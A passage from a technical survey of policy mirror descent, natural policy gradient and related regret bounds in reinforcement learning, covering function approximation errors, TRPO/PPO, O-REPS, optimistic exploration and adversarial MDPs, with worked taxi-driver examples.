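The update is still multiplicative weights in every state, with fitted gains in place of the advantages. A variant called Q-NPG fits the Q-values to the uncentred features instead.

The restricted taxi driver, who must stay with the same probability in both districts, has a log-linear policy with one feature, equal to 1 for staying and 0 for crossing. Under the coin-tossing policy, the true advantage of staying over crossing is 0.275 in the suburb and 1.225 in the centre. The regression weights the districts by the time the driver spends in each and gives w = 0.70 for both. The error err_t, measured against the unrestricted optimum, is 0.26, which adds 2.6 to the bound on the value gap. Further small steps raise the probability of staying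 to 0.92, where the gradient and w_t are both zero. There err_t is 0.30, and 10 times this error equals the entire remaining gap of about 3.

### Estimation, approximation and mismatch

Let w*_t be the best regression solution with unlimited data and length at most W. The error then splits into two parts:

err_t = E*[Adv_t − w*_t·∇ln π_t] + E*[(w*_t − w_t)·∇ln π_t].

The first part remains even with unlimited data and is at most √ε_bias, where the transfer error ε_bias is the mean squared error of the best fit, measured on the comparator's states and actions. The second part comes from finite data. The regression keeps the excess squared error below ε_stat only on the distribution its data are drawn from, so the proof has to convert this into a bound on the comparator's distribution.

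The conversion has two steps. Suppose every episode starts from a distribution ν over state-action pairs. The data then contain at least a share 1−γ of ν, so moving from the data to ν costs a factor of 1/(1−γ). Moving from ν to the comparator costs the relative condition number κ, the largest value over all directions w of

E*[(w·∇ln π_t)²] / E_ν[(w·∇ln π_t)²].

The full bound for the best of the T policies is

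W√(2L ln A/T)/(1−γ) + √(κε_stat/(1−γ)³) + √ε_bias/(1−γ).

A large κ means that the comparator relies on some direction in feature space that the starting distribution hardly explores. κ need not grow with the number of states. For Q-NPG with n features, Agarwal and colleagues show that there is always a ν, supported on at most n² state-action pairs, that gives κ ≤ n, and that it can be found from the features alone. But the Q-NPG bound has an extra factor of 4A inside both square roots, because its proof has to control the Q-errors for the actions of both π* and π_t.

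A small transfer error is harder to guarantee. The transfer error is at most ε_approx, the fitting error on the algorithm's own data, multiplied by 1/(1−γ) and by the largest ratio of the comparator's distribution to ν. With a million state-action pairs and a uniform ν, this ratio can be a million. The bound on the estimation error doesn't include this ratio because the error is a difference between two linear functions. Unlike the residual of a misspecified model, such a difference can't be large in a few states and negligible along the same feature directions elsewhere.

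Keeping these terms small over long horizons requires small errors. With γ = 0.99, κ = 10 and returns of up to 100, keeping the estimation term below 1 requires ε_stat ≤ 10⁻⁷, a root-mean-square error of about 0.0003. The transfer term stays below 1 if its root-mean-square error is at most 0.01. Under extra conditions on the features, least squares makes ε_stat fall like 1/N instead of 1/√N, so reducing the estimation term tenfold takes 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times as much.

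### When an update can make the policy worse

With exact values, the 1/T proof relied on the fact that no update lowers the return. Now let ĝ_t(s,a) be the estimated gains that the update uses, centred to average zero under π_t. The earlier improvement formula acquires an error term:

J(π_{t+1}) − J(π_t) = (1/((1−γ)η)) Σ_s d_{t+1}(s)[KL(π_{t+1}(·|s)‖π_t(·|s)) + ln Z_t(s)] + (1/(1−γ)) E_{t+1}[Adv_t − ĝ_t],

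where E_{t+1} averages over the states and actions of the new policy. The last term can be negative and outweigh the rest. If the coin-tossing taxi driver gets the sign of the centre's advantages wrong, one update with η = 1 lowers the return from 3.63 to 2.65.

The new error term also depends on the distribution of π_{t+1}, which has not yet collected any data. A telescoping proof therefore needs accurate gains under each new policy's distribution as well as the comparator's, while the regret lemma needs them only under the comparator's. For this reason, Agarwal and colleagues expect faster rates to require stronger control of the errors.

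In *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization*, Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini (2023) assume that control and recover the faster rates. Their algorithm fits a function f_{t+1}, which may be a neural network, to the Q-values plus a term that carries over the previous policy. It then projects the result onto the probability distributions over actions in each state. With a KL penalty, the target is Q_t + (η_{t−1}/η_t)f_t, and the new policy is proportional to exp(η_t f_{t+1}).

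The analysis makes three assumptions. The mean squared regression error is at most ε_approx at every update. The regression data cover the state-action distributions of both π* and π_{t+1}, as well as their states combined with the actions of π_t, with a mean squared density ratio of at most C. Finally, no state is more than ν_max times as common under π* as under any π_t. An update can then lower the return by at most 2√(Cε_approx)/(1−γ). With non-decreasing step sizes, the average gap falls like 1/T, and with geometrically growing ones the last policy's gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/ν_max per update. In both cases it stops at an error floor of

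2(1+ν_max)√(Cε_approx)/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.99, ν_max = 100 and C = 4, a floor of 1 requires a root-mean-square error of about 0.000025, so the better rate in T helps little unless the estimated values are extremely accurate.

*Fast Convergence of Softmax Policy Mirror Ascent* (Asad, Babanezhad and colleagues, 2024) obtains a geometric rate for a different update, π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s)(1 + η Adv_t(s,a)), which matches the NPG update to first order in η. With restricted policies, this update converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size is proportional to 1/ρ_min, where ρ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state. 1/ρ_min is at least the number of states. The rate depends on a quantity that stayed above zero in the experiments, but Asad and colleagues could not prove that it always does.

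### Committing to a bad action

Noise can make NPG converge to a bad policy, as well as slow it down. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies a problem with a single state and fixed, positive rewards, where the only randomness is the policy's choice of action. As in the bandit version of MDP-E, the learner estimates the reward as r(a)/π_t(a) for the sampled action a and as zero for every other action. These estimates are correct on average, but NPG with a constant step size still has a positive probability of converging to any action, including the worst.

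Each time the policy samples an action, that action's parameter rises by at least ηr(a) while the others don't change. This makes the policy more likely to sample the same action again, which raises its parameter further. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.5, the policy starts by choosing each with equal probability, and η = 1. The probability that the policy only ever samples the worse action is about 24%. With η = 0.1, it drops to about seven in a million. The policy can also lock onto the worse action after sampling both at first.

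This doesn't contradict the regret lemma, which requires a bound W on the update vectors. No such bound exists here, because the estimate r(a)/π_t(a) has no upper limit as π_t(a) approaches zero. But it does limit the earlier argument that multiplicative weights averages out noise, because that argument assumed a fresh estimate for every action at every update, regardless of the policy.

Mei and colleagues measure how quickly an algorithm commits to an action by supposing that it samples that action forever. If the total probability of the other actions then shrinks like 1/t^α, the largest such α is the committal rate. An algorithm can reach the optimum with certainty only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every suboptimal action. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1 and converges to the optimum in probability, while NPG has an infinite rate. As a result, a broad class of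 algorithms that cannot distinguish good actions from bad in advance can either converge faster than 1/t or reach the optimum with certainty, but not both.

A well-chosen baseline removes the problem. When a baseline b is subtracted from the sampled reward, each update changes the sampled action's parameter, relative to the others, by η(r(a) − b)/π_t(a). If b lies between the best and second-best rewards, sampling a suboptimal action lowers its probability, and NPG converges to the optimum with probability 1 even though the variance of its updates still grows without bound. But choosing such a b requires knowing roughly what the best reward is. If b exceeds every reward, each sampled action loses probability and the policy never converges.

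A simpler remedy is to run the algorithm several times independently. If each run fails with probability 0.3, the chance that six runs all fail is less than 0.001. Mei and colleagues see this as one reason practitioners need several random seeds. They assume noiseless rewards and leave open which of their conclusions hold when the rewards are also noisy.

### TRPO and PPO as approximate mirror descent

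Two of the most widely used policy-gradient methods aim to keep successive policies close. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, maximises the expected advantage subject to a limit δ on the average of KL(π_t‖π). It computes a natural-gradient step and shortens it until the new policy meets the limit. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, drops the constraint and clips the ratio π(a|s)/π_t(a|s) in its objective. With a clipping range of 0.2, an action with a positive advantage contributes no gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2. Other samples still change the shared parameters, so the ratio can move further from 1.

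Neu, Jonsson and Gómez argued in 2017 that several such methods are approximate forms of mirror descent or the related dual averaging, and that an exact version of TRPO converges to the optimal policy. Shani, Efroni and Mannor analysed a tabular variant of TRPO in 2020. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani and colleagues, 2020) gives this variant's convergence rates as 1/√T for the original problem and about 1/T with entropy regularisation. In 2019, Liu and colleagues proved that a variant of PPO that uses very wide neural networks, and a KL penalty instead of clipping, reaches the global optimum at a sublinear rate.

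The real algorithms differ from these models in ways that affect the proofs. TRPO uses KL(π_t‖π), while mirror descent uses KL(π‖π_t). If TRPO's KL is used as a penalty, the exact maximiser is π(a|s) = π_t(a|s)/(c − ηAdv_t(s,a)), where c is a normalising constant. This update matches multiplicative weights only to first order in η.

With a tabular policy, an algorithm can solve each state's maximisation separately, so the weights given to different states have no effect. With a neural network, improving the policy in one state can worsen it in another, so the weights matter. TRPO and PPO weight states by how often the current policy visits them, whereas the performance difference lemma weights them by how often the comparator does. A state that the current policy almost never reaches can therefore get a poor update even if the best policy spends most of its time there. The proofs exclude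 this case by assuming good coverage, and they also assume bounded critic errors and nearly exact solutions to each maximisation. Practitioners do not check these conditions and usually keep the last policy, although the regret lemma covers only the average or best one.

### The MDPO experiments

Tomar and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with an algorithm closer to the theory. Mirror descent policy optimisation (MDPO) takes several stochastic gradient steps on

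E[Adv_t(s,a)] − (1/η_t) E[KL(π(·|s)‖π_t(·|s))]

and then collects new data. A single step would not be enough, because the KL penalty has zero gradient at π = π_t, and the method would reduce to ordinary policy gradient. The step size falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the run. Tomar and colleagues motivate this schedule by mirror-descent theory, but its average is ½ however long the run, whereas the regret bound calls for a step size of order 1/√T.

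Tomar and colleagues compared MDPO with TRPO and PPO on simulated robot-control tasks from OpenAI Gym, using five random seeds per method. They tested the algorithms both in bare form and with the implementation tricks found in public code, such as reward normalisation and a decaying learning rate. MDPO did as well as or better than the others overall, and TRPO consistently beat PPO both with and without the tricks. Much of PPO's advantage in earlier work had come from the tricks. The conference version (Tomar et al., 2022) added a comparison with PPO on 21 Atari games.

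An off-policy version of MDPO trains on stored data from earlier policies. If its penalty measures distance from the uniform policy instead of the previous policy, it becomes nearly the same as soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that was derived in a quite different way.

Tomar and colleagues concluded that TRPO's hard constraint was unnecessary for good performance. Asad and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same protocol and found that constrained TRPO was the best method on the robot-control tasks, ahead of MDPO and their own algorithm, but did much worse on Atari. They suspect that its approximate natural-gradient computation works poorly with the convolutional networks used there. The experiments support mirror descent as a workable design, but they do not test its regret bound.

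### Politex

Politex, the variant of MDP-E with estimated Q-values, stays closer to the experts algorithm. It divides a run of T steps into phases, follows one policy throughout each phase, and estimates that policy's Q-function from the data. The next policy is a softmax of the sum of all estimates so far:

π_{i+1}(a|s) ∝ exp(η Σ_{j≤i} Q̂_j(s,a)).

With linear Q-functions, storing the sum takes only one weight vector. With neural networks, an exact implementation has to keep every past network.

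The original regret bound of order T^{3/4} comes from choosing the phase length to balance two sources of regret. If phases last τ steps, there are T/τ updates, and the experts bound contributes regret of order T/√(T/τ) = √(Tτ). Each estimate uses τ steps of data and has an error of order 1/√τ, which contributes regret of order T/√τ. Setting τ = √T makes both terms of order T^{3/4}.

Lazić and colleagues reached √T regret by bounding the estimation errors from all phases together. The regret depends on the sum of these errors, and random errors from different phases largely cancel. The bound therefore depends on the accuracy of the average Q-function, which draws on all T steps of data, so the phases can be much shorter. The analysis also suggested a more efficient implementation for neural networks, in which a single Q-function learns from a buffer of all past data.

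Politex's analysis requires the data to cover the features well under every policy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this condition does not hold in general, even for tabular problems. Their bound requires good coverage relative to only one comparator. A later version of Politex with added exploration similarly relaxes the requirement.

### Solving the mirror step inexactly

Even with exact advantages, a neural-network policy only approximately maximises the mirror-descent objective. *The Hidden Cost of Approximation in Online Mirror Descent* (Schlisselberg, Sherman and colleagues, 2026) analyses how large this error can be before it spoils the regret bound. It allows each step to miss the optimum of the objective η × gain − divergence by up to ε.

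With a KL penalty, the update is sensitive to small solver errors. When an action with small probability x becomes the better one, the exact update improves the objective by only about xη²/2. If this is less than the solver's tolerance ε, the solver may leave the policy unchanged. After many rounds of bad gains for the action, x can be as small as e^(−ηT/3), so the policy can stay stuck for all the remaining rounds, and its regret can be proportional to T.

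Other penalties avoid this because they are steeper near the boundary. With the log-barrier, −Σ_a ln p(a), or a Tsallis penalty with 0 < q < 1, probabilities can shrink only polynomially in T. For four actions, a million rounds and η = 0.001, the tolerated errors are roughly as follows, ignoring constants except in the second row.

| Penalty | Gains | Tolerated error ε |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | adversarial | 10⁻¹² |
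| KL | adversarial | between 10⁻²³⁰ and 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| Log-barrier | adversarial | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Tsallis, q = ½ | adversarial | 10⁻²³ |
| KL | independent draws from one distribution | 10⁻²⁵ |

KL recovers because, with independent draws, an action rarely falls far behind and then becomes the best. This recovery can fail if the learner must choose from a restricted set of distributions. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that, on some such sets, a polynomially small error still leads to regret of order T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors.

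Keeping every probability above a fixed minimum also protects the KL update, since it limits the curvature of the penalty. Working from the total of past gains, as Politex does, protects it too, because follow-the-regularised-leader solves a new problem in each round and earlier solving errors do not accumulate. The proof that KL can suffer regret proportional to T assumes both adversarial gains and the worst permitted solving errors. The Q-values of a fixed MDP are easier to handle than adversarial gains, but their order can still reverse, as the taxi driver's did in the suburb after one update.

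### Beyond compatible function approximation

The bounds based on compatible function approximation can be useless for a restricted policy class even when the algorithm works. In the restricted taxi driver example, the comparator is the best policy in the class, which has a staying probability of 0.92. Small natural-gradient steps converge to this policy, so the true gap tends to zero. But the policy's advantages still differ between the districts and one feature can't fit them, so the term √ε_bias/(1−γ) tends to 4.8.

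Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, replace the fitting condition with one on the shape of the return. For every policy π in the class Π, they assume that

max_{π̃∈Π} J(π̃) − J(π) ≤ C_* max_{π̃∈Π} ⟨∇J(π), π̃ − π⟩ + ε_vgd.

In words, if no policy in the class offers a first-order improvement on π, then π is within ε_vgd of the best in the class. Sherman and colleagues call this condition variational gradient dominance. The taxi driver's return is a concave function of the staying probability, so the condition holds with C_* = 1 and ε_vgd = 0. Sherman and colleagues give another small example where it holds with the same constants, but where the bound on the gap based on the fitting error is at least ten times the largest possible return.

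Their proof gives up the state-by-state regret argument. It treats the return as a smooth, non-concave function and measures distances between policies by weighting each state according to the current policy's visits. The size of the policy class in this distance does not grow with the number of states, so neither does the bound. With H = 1/(1−γ), the optimisation error after T updates is of order

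C_*²H³A^{3/2}/T^{2/3} for a Euclidean penalty, and C_*²H³A^{3/2}/T^{2/7} for a KL penalty.

Reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as many updates with the Euclidean penalty and about 3,200 times as many with KL, compared with 100 times for a 1/√T rate. Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.1 for the taxi driver would take about 5 million Euclidean updates or 4 × 10¹⁵ KL updates. Estimation error also contributes more as T grows, in proportion to T^{1/6} for the Euclidean penalty and T^{4/7} for KL, so longer runs require better estimates.

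The theorem requires a convex policy class, in which averaging the action probabilities of two policies gives another policy in the class. The restricted taxi policies satisfy this, but the policies that a neural network can represent generally do not. Sherman and colleagues also show that a general form of the fitting conditions implies gradient dominance, so for convex classes, assuming gradient dominance is strictly weaker than assuming those conditions.

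## Learning while exploring: O-REPS and optimistic policy optimisation

The bounds for restricted policies assume that the data already cover the states and actions of a good policy. A learner in an unfamiliar environment has to collect such data itself and loses reward while it does so. The usual measure of success is then the total regret over K episodes,

Regret_K = Σ_k (J_k(π*) − J_k(π_k)),

where π_k is the policy in episode k, J_k(π) is the expected total reward of π under that episode's rewards, and π* is the best fixed policy in hindsight. Each episode has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. The learner updates its policy once per episode unless stated otherwise, so K takes the place of T. There are S states at each step and A actions, and both the policy and the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. Some papers count the states of all H steps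 together, which changes how their bounds depend on H. All the bounds below use S states per step.

If the rewards stay the same, dividing the regret by K gives the value gap of the mixture policy.

### Mirror descent on occupancy measures

In an episodic problem, the occupancy measure q(s,a) is the probability of visiting the pair (s,a) at a given step. The return is the sum of q(s,a)r(s,a) over all steps and pairs, so it is linear in q. It is not linear in the policy, because the probability of reaching a late state is a product of earlier action probabilities. A set of numbers q is a valid occupancy measure if it sums to one at every step and satisfies the flow constraint

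Σ_a q(s′,a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) q(s,a),

with s′ one step later than s. These conditions are linear too, so the valid measures form a convex set. Choosing a policy for each episode becomes a single online linear problem, and dividing q(s,a) by the total for its state recovers the policy.

In 2013, Zimin and Neu, in *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, applied mirror descent to this problem. Their algorithm, O-REPS, knows the transition probabilities and chooses the valid q that maximises

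Σ q(s,a) r_k(s,a) − (1/η) D(q‖q_k),

where D is the sum of the KL divergences at the H steps. Its predecessor, relative entropy policy search (REPS), which Peters, Mülling and Altun published in 2010, sets a hard limit on D instead of a penalty. Neu, Jonsson and Gómez point out in *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) that this only amounts to a different step size.

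The regret bound follows from the experts proof. Without the flow constraints, each step would be an experts problem with SA experts and gains between 0 and 1. Multiplicative weights satisfies the one-round inequality at every step, with a step term of η²/8. Projecting the result onto the valid measures can't increase its divergence from any valid comparator, so the divergences still cancel when we sum over episodes. The regret is at most D(q*‖q_1)/η + ηHK/8, where q* is the occupancy measure of π*. If the initial divergence is at most H ln(SA), tuning η gives

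H√(K ln(SA)/2).

Zimin and Neu's own constant is 2√2 times as large. They also start from the uniform policy, for which the divergence can exceed the limit H ln(SA). Suppose that at each step one of two actions keeps the learner on a good path and the other leaves it permanently. After ten steps, the path's divergence from the uniform policy is 55 ln 2, or about 38, while the limit is about 14. The limit holds if the algorithm starts from the occupancy measure with the highest entropy. With a uniform start, the divergence is at most H(H+1)(ln A)/2, which gives a regret of at most (H/2)√((H+1)K ln A).

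Under bandit feedback, O-REPS divides each observed loss by q_k(s,a), which it computes exactly, and its regret is of order H√(SAK) up to logarithms. The earlier bandit version of MDP-E required every policy to visit every state with some minimum probability. O-REPS works without this condition, so it also applies to deterministic problems such as finding a shortest path when travel times keep changing. Zimin and Neu give lower bounds that match both of their rates up to constants and logarithms.

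### The projection and its cost

O-REPS could multiply each q_k(s,a) by exp(ηr_k(s,a)) in closed form, but the result would usually violate the flow constraints. A learner can't raise the probability of a rewarding state without changing the actions that lead there. After the KL projection, the new measure is

q_{k+1}(s,a) ∝ q_k(s,a) exp(ηr_k(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′) − v(s)),

normalised at each step. The function v has one value per state and step, and minimises the sum of the logarithms of the H normalising constants. This is a convex problem without constraints, but it has no closed-form solution. Evaluating its objective once takes of order HS²A operations, as much as computing all the Q-values of a policy, and a numerical solver needs many evaluations per episode.

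*Refined Analysis of FPL for Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* studies follow-the-perturbed-leader, an alternative that takes less computation when the learner sees all rewards. The algorithm needs only one pass of value iteration per episode. The paper improves the regret bound's dependence on the numbers of states and actions from polynomial to the best possible order, but the bound has a looser dependence on the horizon.

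Dividing out the state probabilities turns the O-REPS update into

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(ηr_k(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) v(s′)).

The state-wise update of MDP-E has the same form, with η times the current policy's value function in place of v. Unlike that value function, v takes into account how the policy will change at later steps. Suppose the taxi driver works three-hour episodes that begin in the suburb. The best policy crosses at once and earns 2, while staying in the suburb earns 1.5. If the driver initially chooses by tossing a coin, a state-wise update with η = 5 lowers the probability of crossing in the first hour from 0.5 to 0.22, because a coin-tossing driver makes poor use of the centre. The O-REPS update with the same η raises it to 0.64. As η tends to infinity, O-REPS moves straight to an optimal policy for the latest rewards, while the state-wise update becomes one step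 of policy iteration.

### Adding a bonus to the Q-values

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner must estimate them from its own episodes. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combined multiplicative updates with optimism, which means treating uncertain actions as if they were good. Its algorithm, OPPO, observes each episode's full reward function. *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Efroni, Shani and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version called POMD for learners that see only the rewards they receive.

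In the version for fixed rewards, each episode has three parts:

1. Follow π_k, and update the average rewards r̂ and transition frequencies P̂.
2. Working backwards from the last step, compute Q̂_k(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + b_k(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P̂(s′|s,a) V̂_k(s′), and cut it off at H. V̂_k(s) is the average of Q̂_k(s,a) under π_k.
3. Set π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(ηQ̂_k(s,a)) in every state, whether or not the learner visited it.

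The bonus b_k(s,a) is of order H√(S/n), where n is the number of visits to (s,a) so far. It has this size because the estimated transition probabilities have a total error of order √(S/n), which can shift the estimated value by up to H times as much. With high probability, the bonus makes Q̂_k at least the true reward plus the true expectation of V̂_k at the next state.

### Separating optimisation from estimation

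Define the prediction error as

ι_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V̂_k(s′) − Q̂_k(s,a).

It would be zero with exact values, and the bonus makes it zero or negative. Write E* and E_k for averages over episodes that follow π* and π_k. Summing r = Q̂_k − PV̂_k + ι_k along an episode of π* makes the intermediate values cancel, which gives

J(π*) − V̂_k(s_1) = Σ_h E*[Σ_a (π*(a|s_h) − π_k(a|s_h)) Q̂_k(s_h,a)] + Σ_h E*[ι_k(s_h,a_h)].

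The same calculation for π_k gives J(π_k) − V̂_k(s_1) = Σ_h E_k[ι_k(s_h,a_h)]. Subtracting and summing over episodes splits the regret into an optimisation term,

Σ_k Σ_h E*[Σ_a (π*(a|s_h) − π_k(a|s_h)) Q̂_k(s_h,a)],

and a term for optimism and estimation,

Σ_k Σ_h (E*[ι_k(s_h,a_h)] − E_k[ι_k(s_h,a_h)]).

As in the analysis of MDP-E, the optimisation term weights the states by the comparator's visits, so the experts bound applies in every state. The gains Q̂_k lie between 0 and H, so the regret in one state is at most (ln A)/η + ηKH²/8. Adding up the H steps and setting η = √(8 ln A/K)/H gives an optimisation term of at most

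H²√(K ln A/2).

Efroni and colleagues' bound, √(2H⁴K ln A), is twice as large because they use a looser version of the experts bound.

In the estimation term, the part under π* is at most zero. What remains is the average of −ι_k under the learner's own policy, and −ι_k is at most twice the bonus. The bonus at the nth visit to a pair is of order H√(S/n), and the sum of 1/√n over N visits is at most 2√N. There are HK visits to share among HSA combinations of step, state and action, and the total is largest when they share them equally. The estimation term is therefore of order

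H√S × √(HSA × HK) = H²S√(AK),

up to logarithms. Efroni and colleagues prove a total regret of this order.

The coverage factors in the bounds of Agarwal and colleagues do not appear here. Those bounds require accurate value estimates wherever the comparator goes. With a bonus, overestimating values on the comparator's path does not weaken the bound, and if an overestimate attracts the learner, the learner collects the data that correct it.

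### Why faster optimisation would not help

Both terms grow like √K. Suppose H = 10, S = 100 and A = 4, and the goal is an average regret of 1 per episode, out of a possible 10. Averaged over episodes, the optimisation term falls to this level after about 6,900 episodes, and the estimation term after roughly 400 million, ignoring constants and logarithms in the latter. Even the known lower bound for all algorithms, of order √(SAH³K), corresponds to about 400,000 episodes, and it holds when the rewards are fixed.

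Cai and colleagues note that, with fixed rewards and exact Q-values, policy iteration finds an optimal policy within H episodes, so its total regret is at most H². But when the Q-values have to be estimated from finite data, total regret remains of order √K even if a faster step replaces the multiplicative one.

The optimisation term can affect how the regret bound depends on H. *Nearly Optimal Policy Optimization with Stable at Any Time Guarantee* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reduces the estimation term to the order of the lower bound, √(SAH³K). Its regret bound also includes a term of order √(AH⁴K), the same order as the state-wise regret bound for the Euclidean penalty it uses. The total therefore matches the lower bound only when S is at least H and K is large enough to make a further term of order K^{1/4} relatively small. Reducing the estimation term was difficult because POMD's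 estimates are optimistic about the current policy rather than the optimal one. Value-based methods save a factor of √S by comparing their estimates with the fixed optimal value function. Wu and colleagues recover that factor by showing that their value estimates stabilise quickly enough to serve as a reference.

The number of updates also matters when each one requires fresh data, because it multiplies the data needed per update. Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021), in *Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*, reduced the data needed for an error of ε from order 1/ε¹¹ to 1/ε³ in a discounted problem with linear features. Much of the saving came from reusing each batch of data for many updates and starting a new optimisation only when the data had changed substantially.

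### Rewards that change between episodes

With fixed rewards, a greedy step on optimistic values is enough, and many value-based algorithms use one. The greedy step fails when an adversary chooses the rewards, just as follow the leader does in the experts problem. The multiplicative step adjusts the policy only partly to the latest rewards, so its regret bound still holds. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization in Linear Markov Decision* (2023) also identifies this step as key to handling adversarial rewards in problems with linear features.

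If the learner sees every reward function in full, it only has to estimate the transitions, so changing rewards do not add to the estimation term. OPPO's regret is of order dH²√K, up to logarithms, when the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The tabular case, with S states and A actions, needs d = S²A features, so the bound becomes H²S²A√K. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) obtains a smaller tabular bound, H²S√(AK), by extending O-REPS to a set of plausible transition functions that shrinks as data arrive.

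Bandit feedback is harder because averaging past observations doesn't predict an adversary's next choice. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) therefore divide each observed loss by the largest probability of visiting that state-action pair under any plausible transition function. This makes the estimate too low on average, which encourages exploration. Their algorithm, UOB-REPS, keeps the regret at order H²S√(AK).

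The same kind of estimate works less well for state-wise updates. POMD adds a constant γ to the estimate's denominator, so an estimated Q-value can be as large as H/γ. Ignoring factors other than K and γ, the tuned optimisation term is of order √(K/γ). The bias from γ adds regret of order γK. The two terms balance at γ = K^{−1/3}, where their sum is of order K^{2/3}.

*Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Luo, Wei and Lee, 2021) restored the √K rate with "dilated" bonuses. These reward the policy for moving towards states where the estimates have high variance, and their weight grows by a factor of 1 + 1/H with each further step into the future. For linear MDPs without a simulator, the paper's regret bound was a weaker K^{14/15}. Later efficient methods reduced the exponent to 6/7 and then to 4/5.

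### Matching the lower bound

*B²OMD* (Zhang, November 2026) closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds on regret for tabular problems with unknown transitions, adversarial losses and bandit feedback. The regret is of order H^{3/2}√(SAK), which matches the lower bound up to logarithms for large K. For H = 10 and S = 100, this is about 32 times smaller than the order for UOB-REPS. The lower bound comes from problems with fixed losses that differ only in their transitions, so seeing all the losses would not improve the order of the regret.

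The extra factor in UOB-REPS comes from the difference between the learner's assumed and true occupancy measures and from the bias in its loss estimates. Both errors are proportional to the uncertainty about the transitions. Zhang's algorithm holds each policy fixed for about 2S episodes and uses half of them to estimate the policy's values. A correction based on these values makes the losses resemble advantages, and a second correction reduces the bias of the loss estimates. The remaining error is a product of two small uncertainties, and the sum of these products over the run grows only polylogarithmically in K.

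In exchange, the mirror-descent term rises from H√(SAK) to H^{3/2}√(SAK) and becomes the leading term. The penalty combines negative entropy with a log-barrier, because entropy alone would leave an extra factor of √H.

### O-REPS and state-wise updates compared

The table gives the order of the regret with adversarial rewards, ignoring logarithms.

| Transitions and feedback | Update on the occupancy measure | Update in each state |
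|---|---|---|
| Known, all rewards visible | O-REPS: H√K | multiplicative weights: H²√K |
| Unknown, all rewards visible | Rosenberg and Mansour: H²S√(AK) | OPPO: H²S²A√K |
| Unknown, bandit, 2019–2020 | UOB-REPS: H²S√(AK) | POMD: H²S√A · K^{2/3} |
| Unknown, bandit, 2021 | | dilated bonuses: H³S√(AK) |
| Unknown, bandit, 2026 | B²OMD: H^{3/2}√(SAK) | Li and Tsuchiya: H²S√(AK) |

The factor of H in the first row comes from the size of the gains, which are single rewards of at most 1 in O-REPS and Q-values of up to H in the state-wise method.

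The state-wise method is easier to compute. Its update has a closed form, whereas the O-REPS family solves a convex problem in each episode, which grows to HS²A variables when the transitions are unknown. Efroni and colleagues add that it is unclear how to solve this problem when a nonlinear function represents the occupancy measure. State-wise updates extend naturally to neural networks, although the regret bounds then no longer apply directly.

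Neither family needs a mixing-time assumption or good coverage in this setting. Both assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed between episodes and that the learner can estimate them for every state and action if they are unknown. Unlike TRPO and PPO, the state-wise algorithms with these guarantees also update the policy at every state in each episode.

### Contexts, constraints and concave objectives

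A contextual bandit is a problem with H = 1 in which a new situation, called a context, arrives in every round. In *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (February 2026), Levy and Mansour proved that policy optimisation can achieve regret of order √(KA log|F|), up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution and that F, a finite class of candidate loss functions, contains the true one. The bound matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

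Contexts may never repeat, so a bonus based on visit counts would not work. For the current context c, the algorithm instead adds up the probabilities that its past policies would have given to action a:

b_k(c,a) = min{1, (β/2)/(1 + Σ_{i<k} π_i(a|c))},

with β of order √K. The sum is the expected number of times the learner would have tried a if c had come up in every earlier round. Computing it means replaying all the past updates for c, so the total running time grows like K². In experiments on a standard benchmark suite, the algorithm was competitive with leading alternatives.

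Constraints make the policy updates harder to analyse. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, studied problems in which a second quantity, the cost, must stay within a budget on average. The losses are adversarial and fully visible, while the costs are random and the learner sees only those it incurs. The algorithm adds the cost to the loss with a weight that rises when the policy exceeds the budget. They proved that both the regret and the total excess over the budget are of order K^{3/4}, the first sublinear bounds for this setting with linear features.

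The algorithm periodically mixes the policy with the uniform one before an update, to keep the weight on the cost bounded. It doesn't mix before every update because each mixing step makes the set of possible policies more complex, which increases the statistical error. The resulting average regret falls slowly, at order K^{−1/4}. The overspending bound also allows episodes under budget to offset episodes over it, which may not be acceptable if the cost represents physical harm.

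Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, replaced the total reward with a concave function F of the occupancy measure, such as its entropy, which rewards a policy for visiting many different states. By concavity,

F(q*) − F(q_k) ≤ ⟨∇F(q_k), q* − q_k⟩.

The right-hand side is an ordinary gap in return, with ∇F(q_k) as the reward function. These "pseudo-rewards" change at every update even though the environment stays the same, so an argument that covers changing rewards suits this problem. The algorithm estimates the pseudo-rewards, adds a bonus and takes a natural-policy-gradient step.

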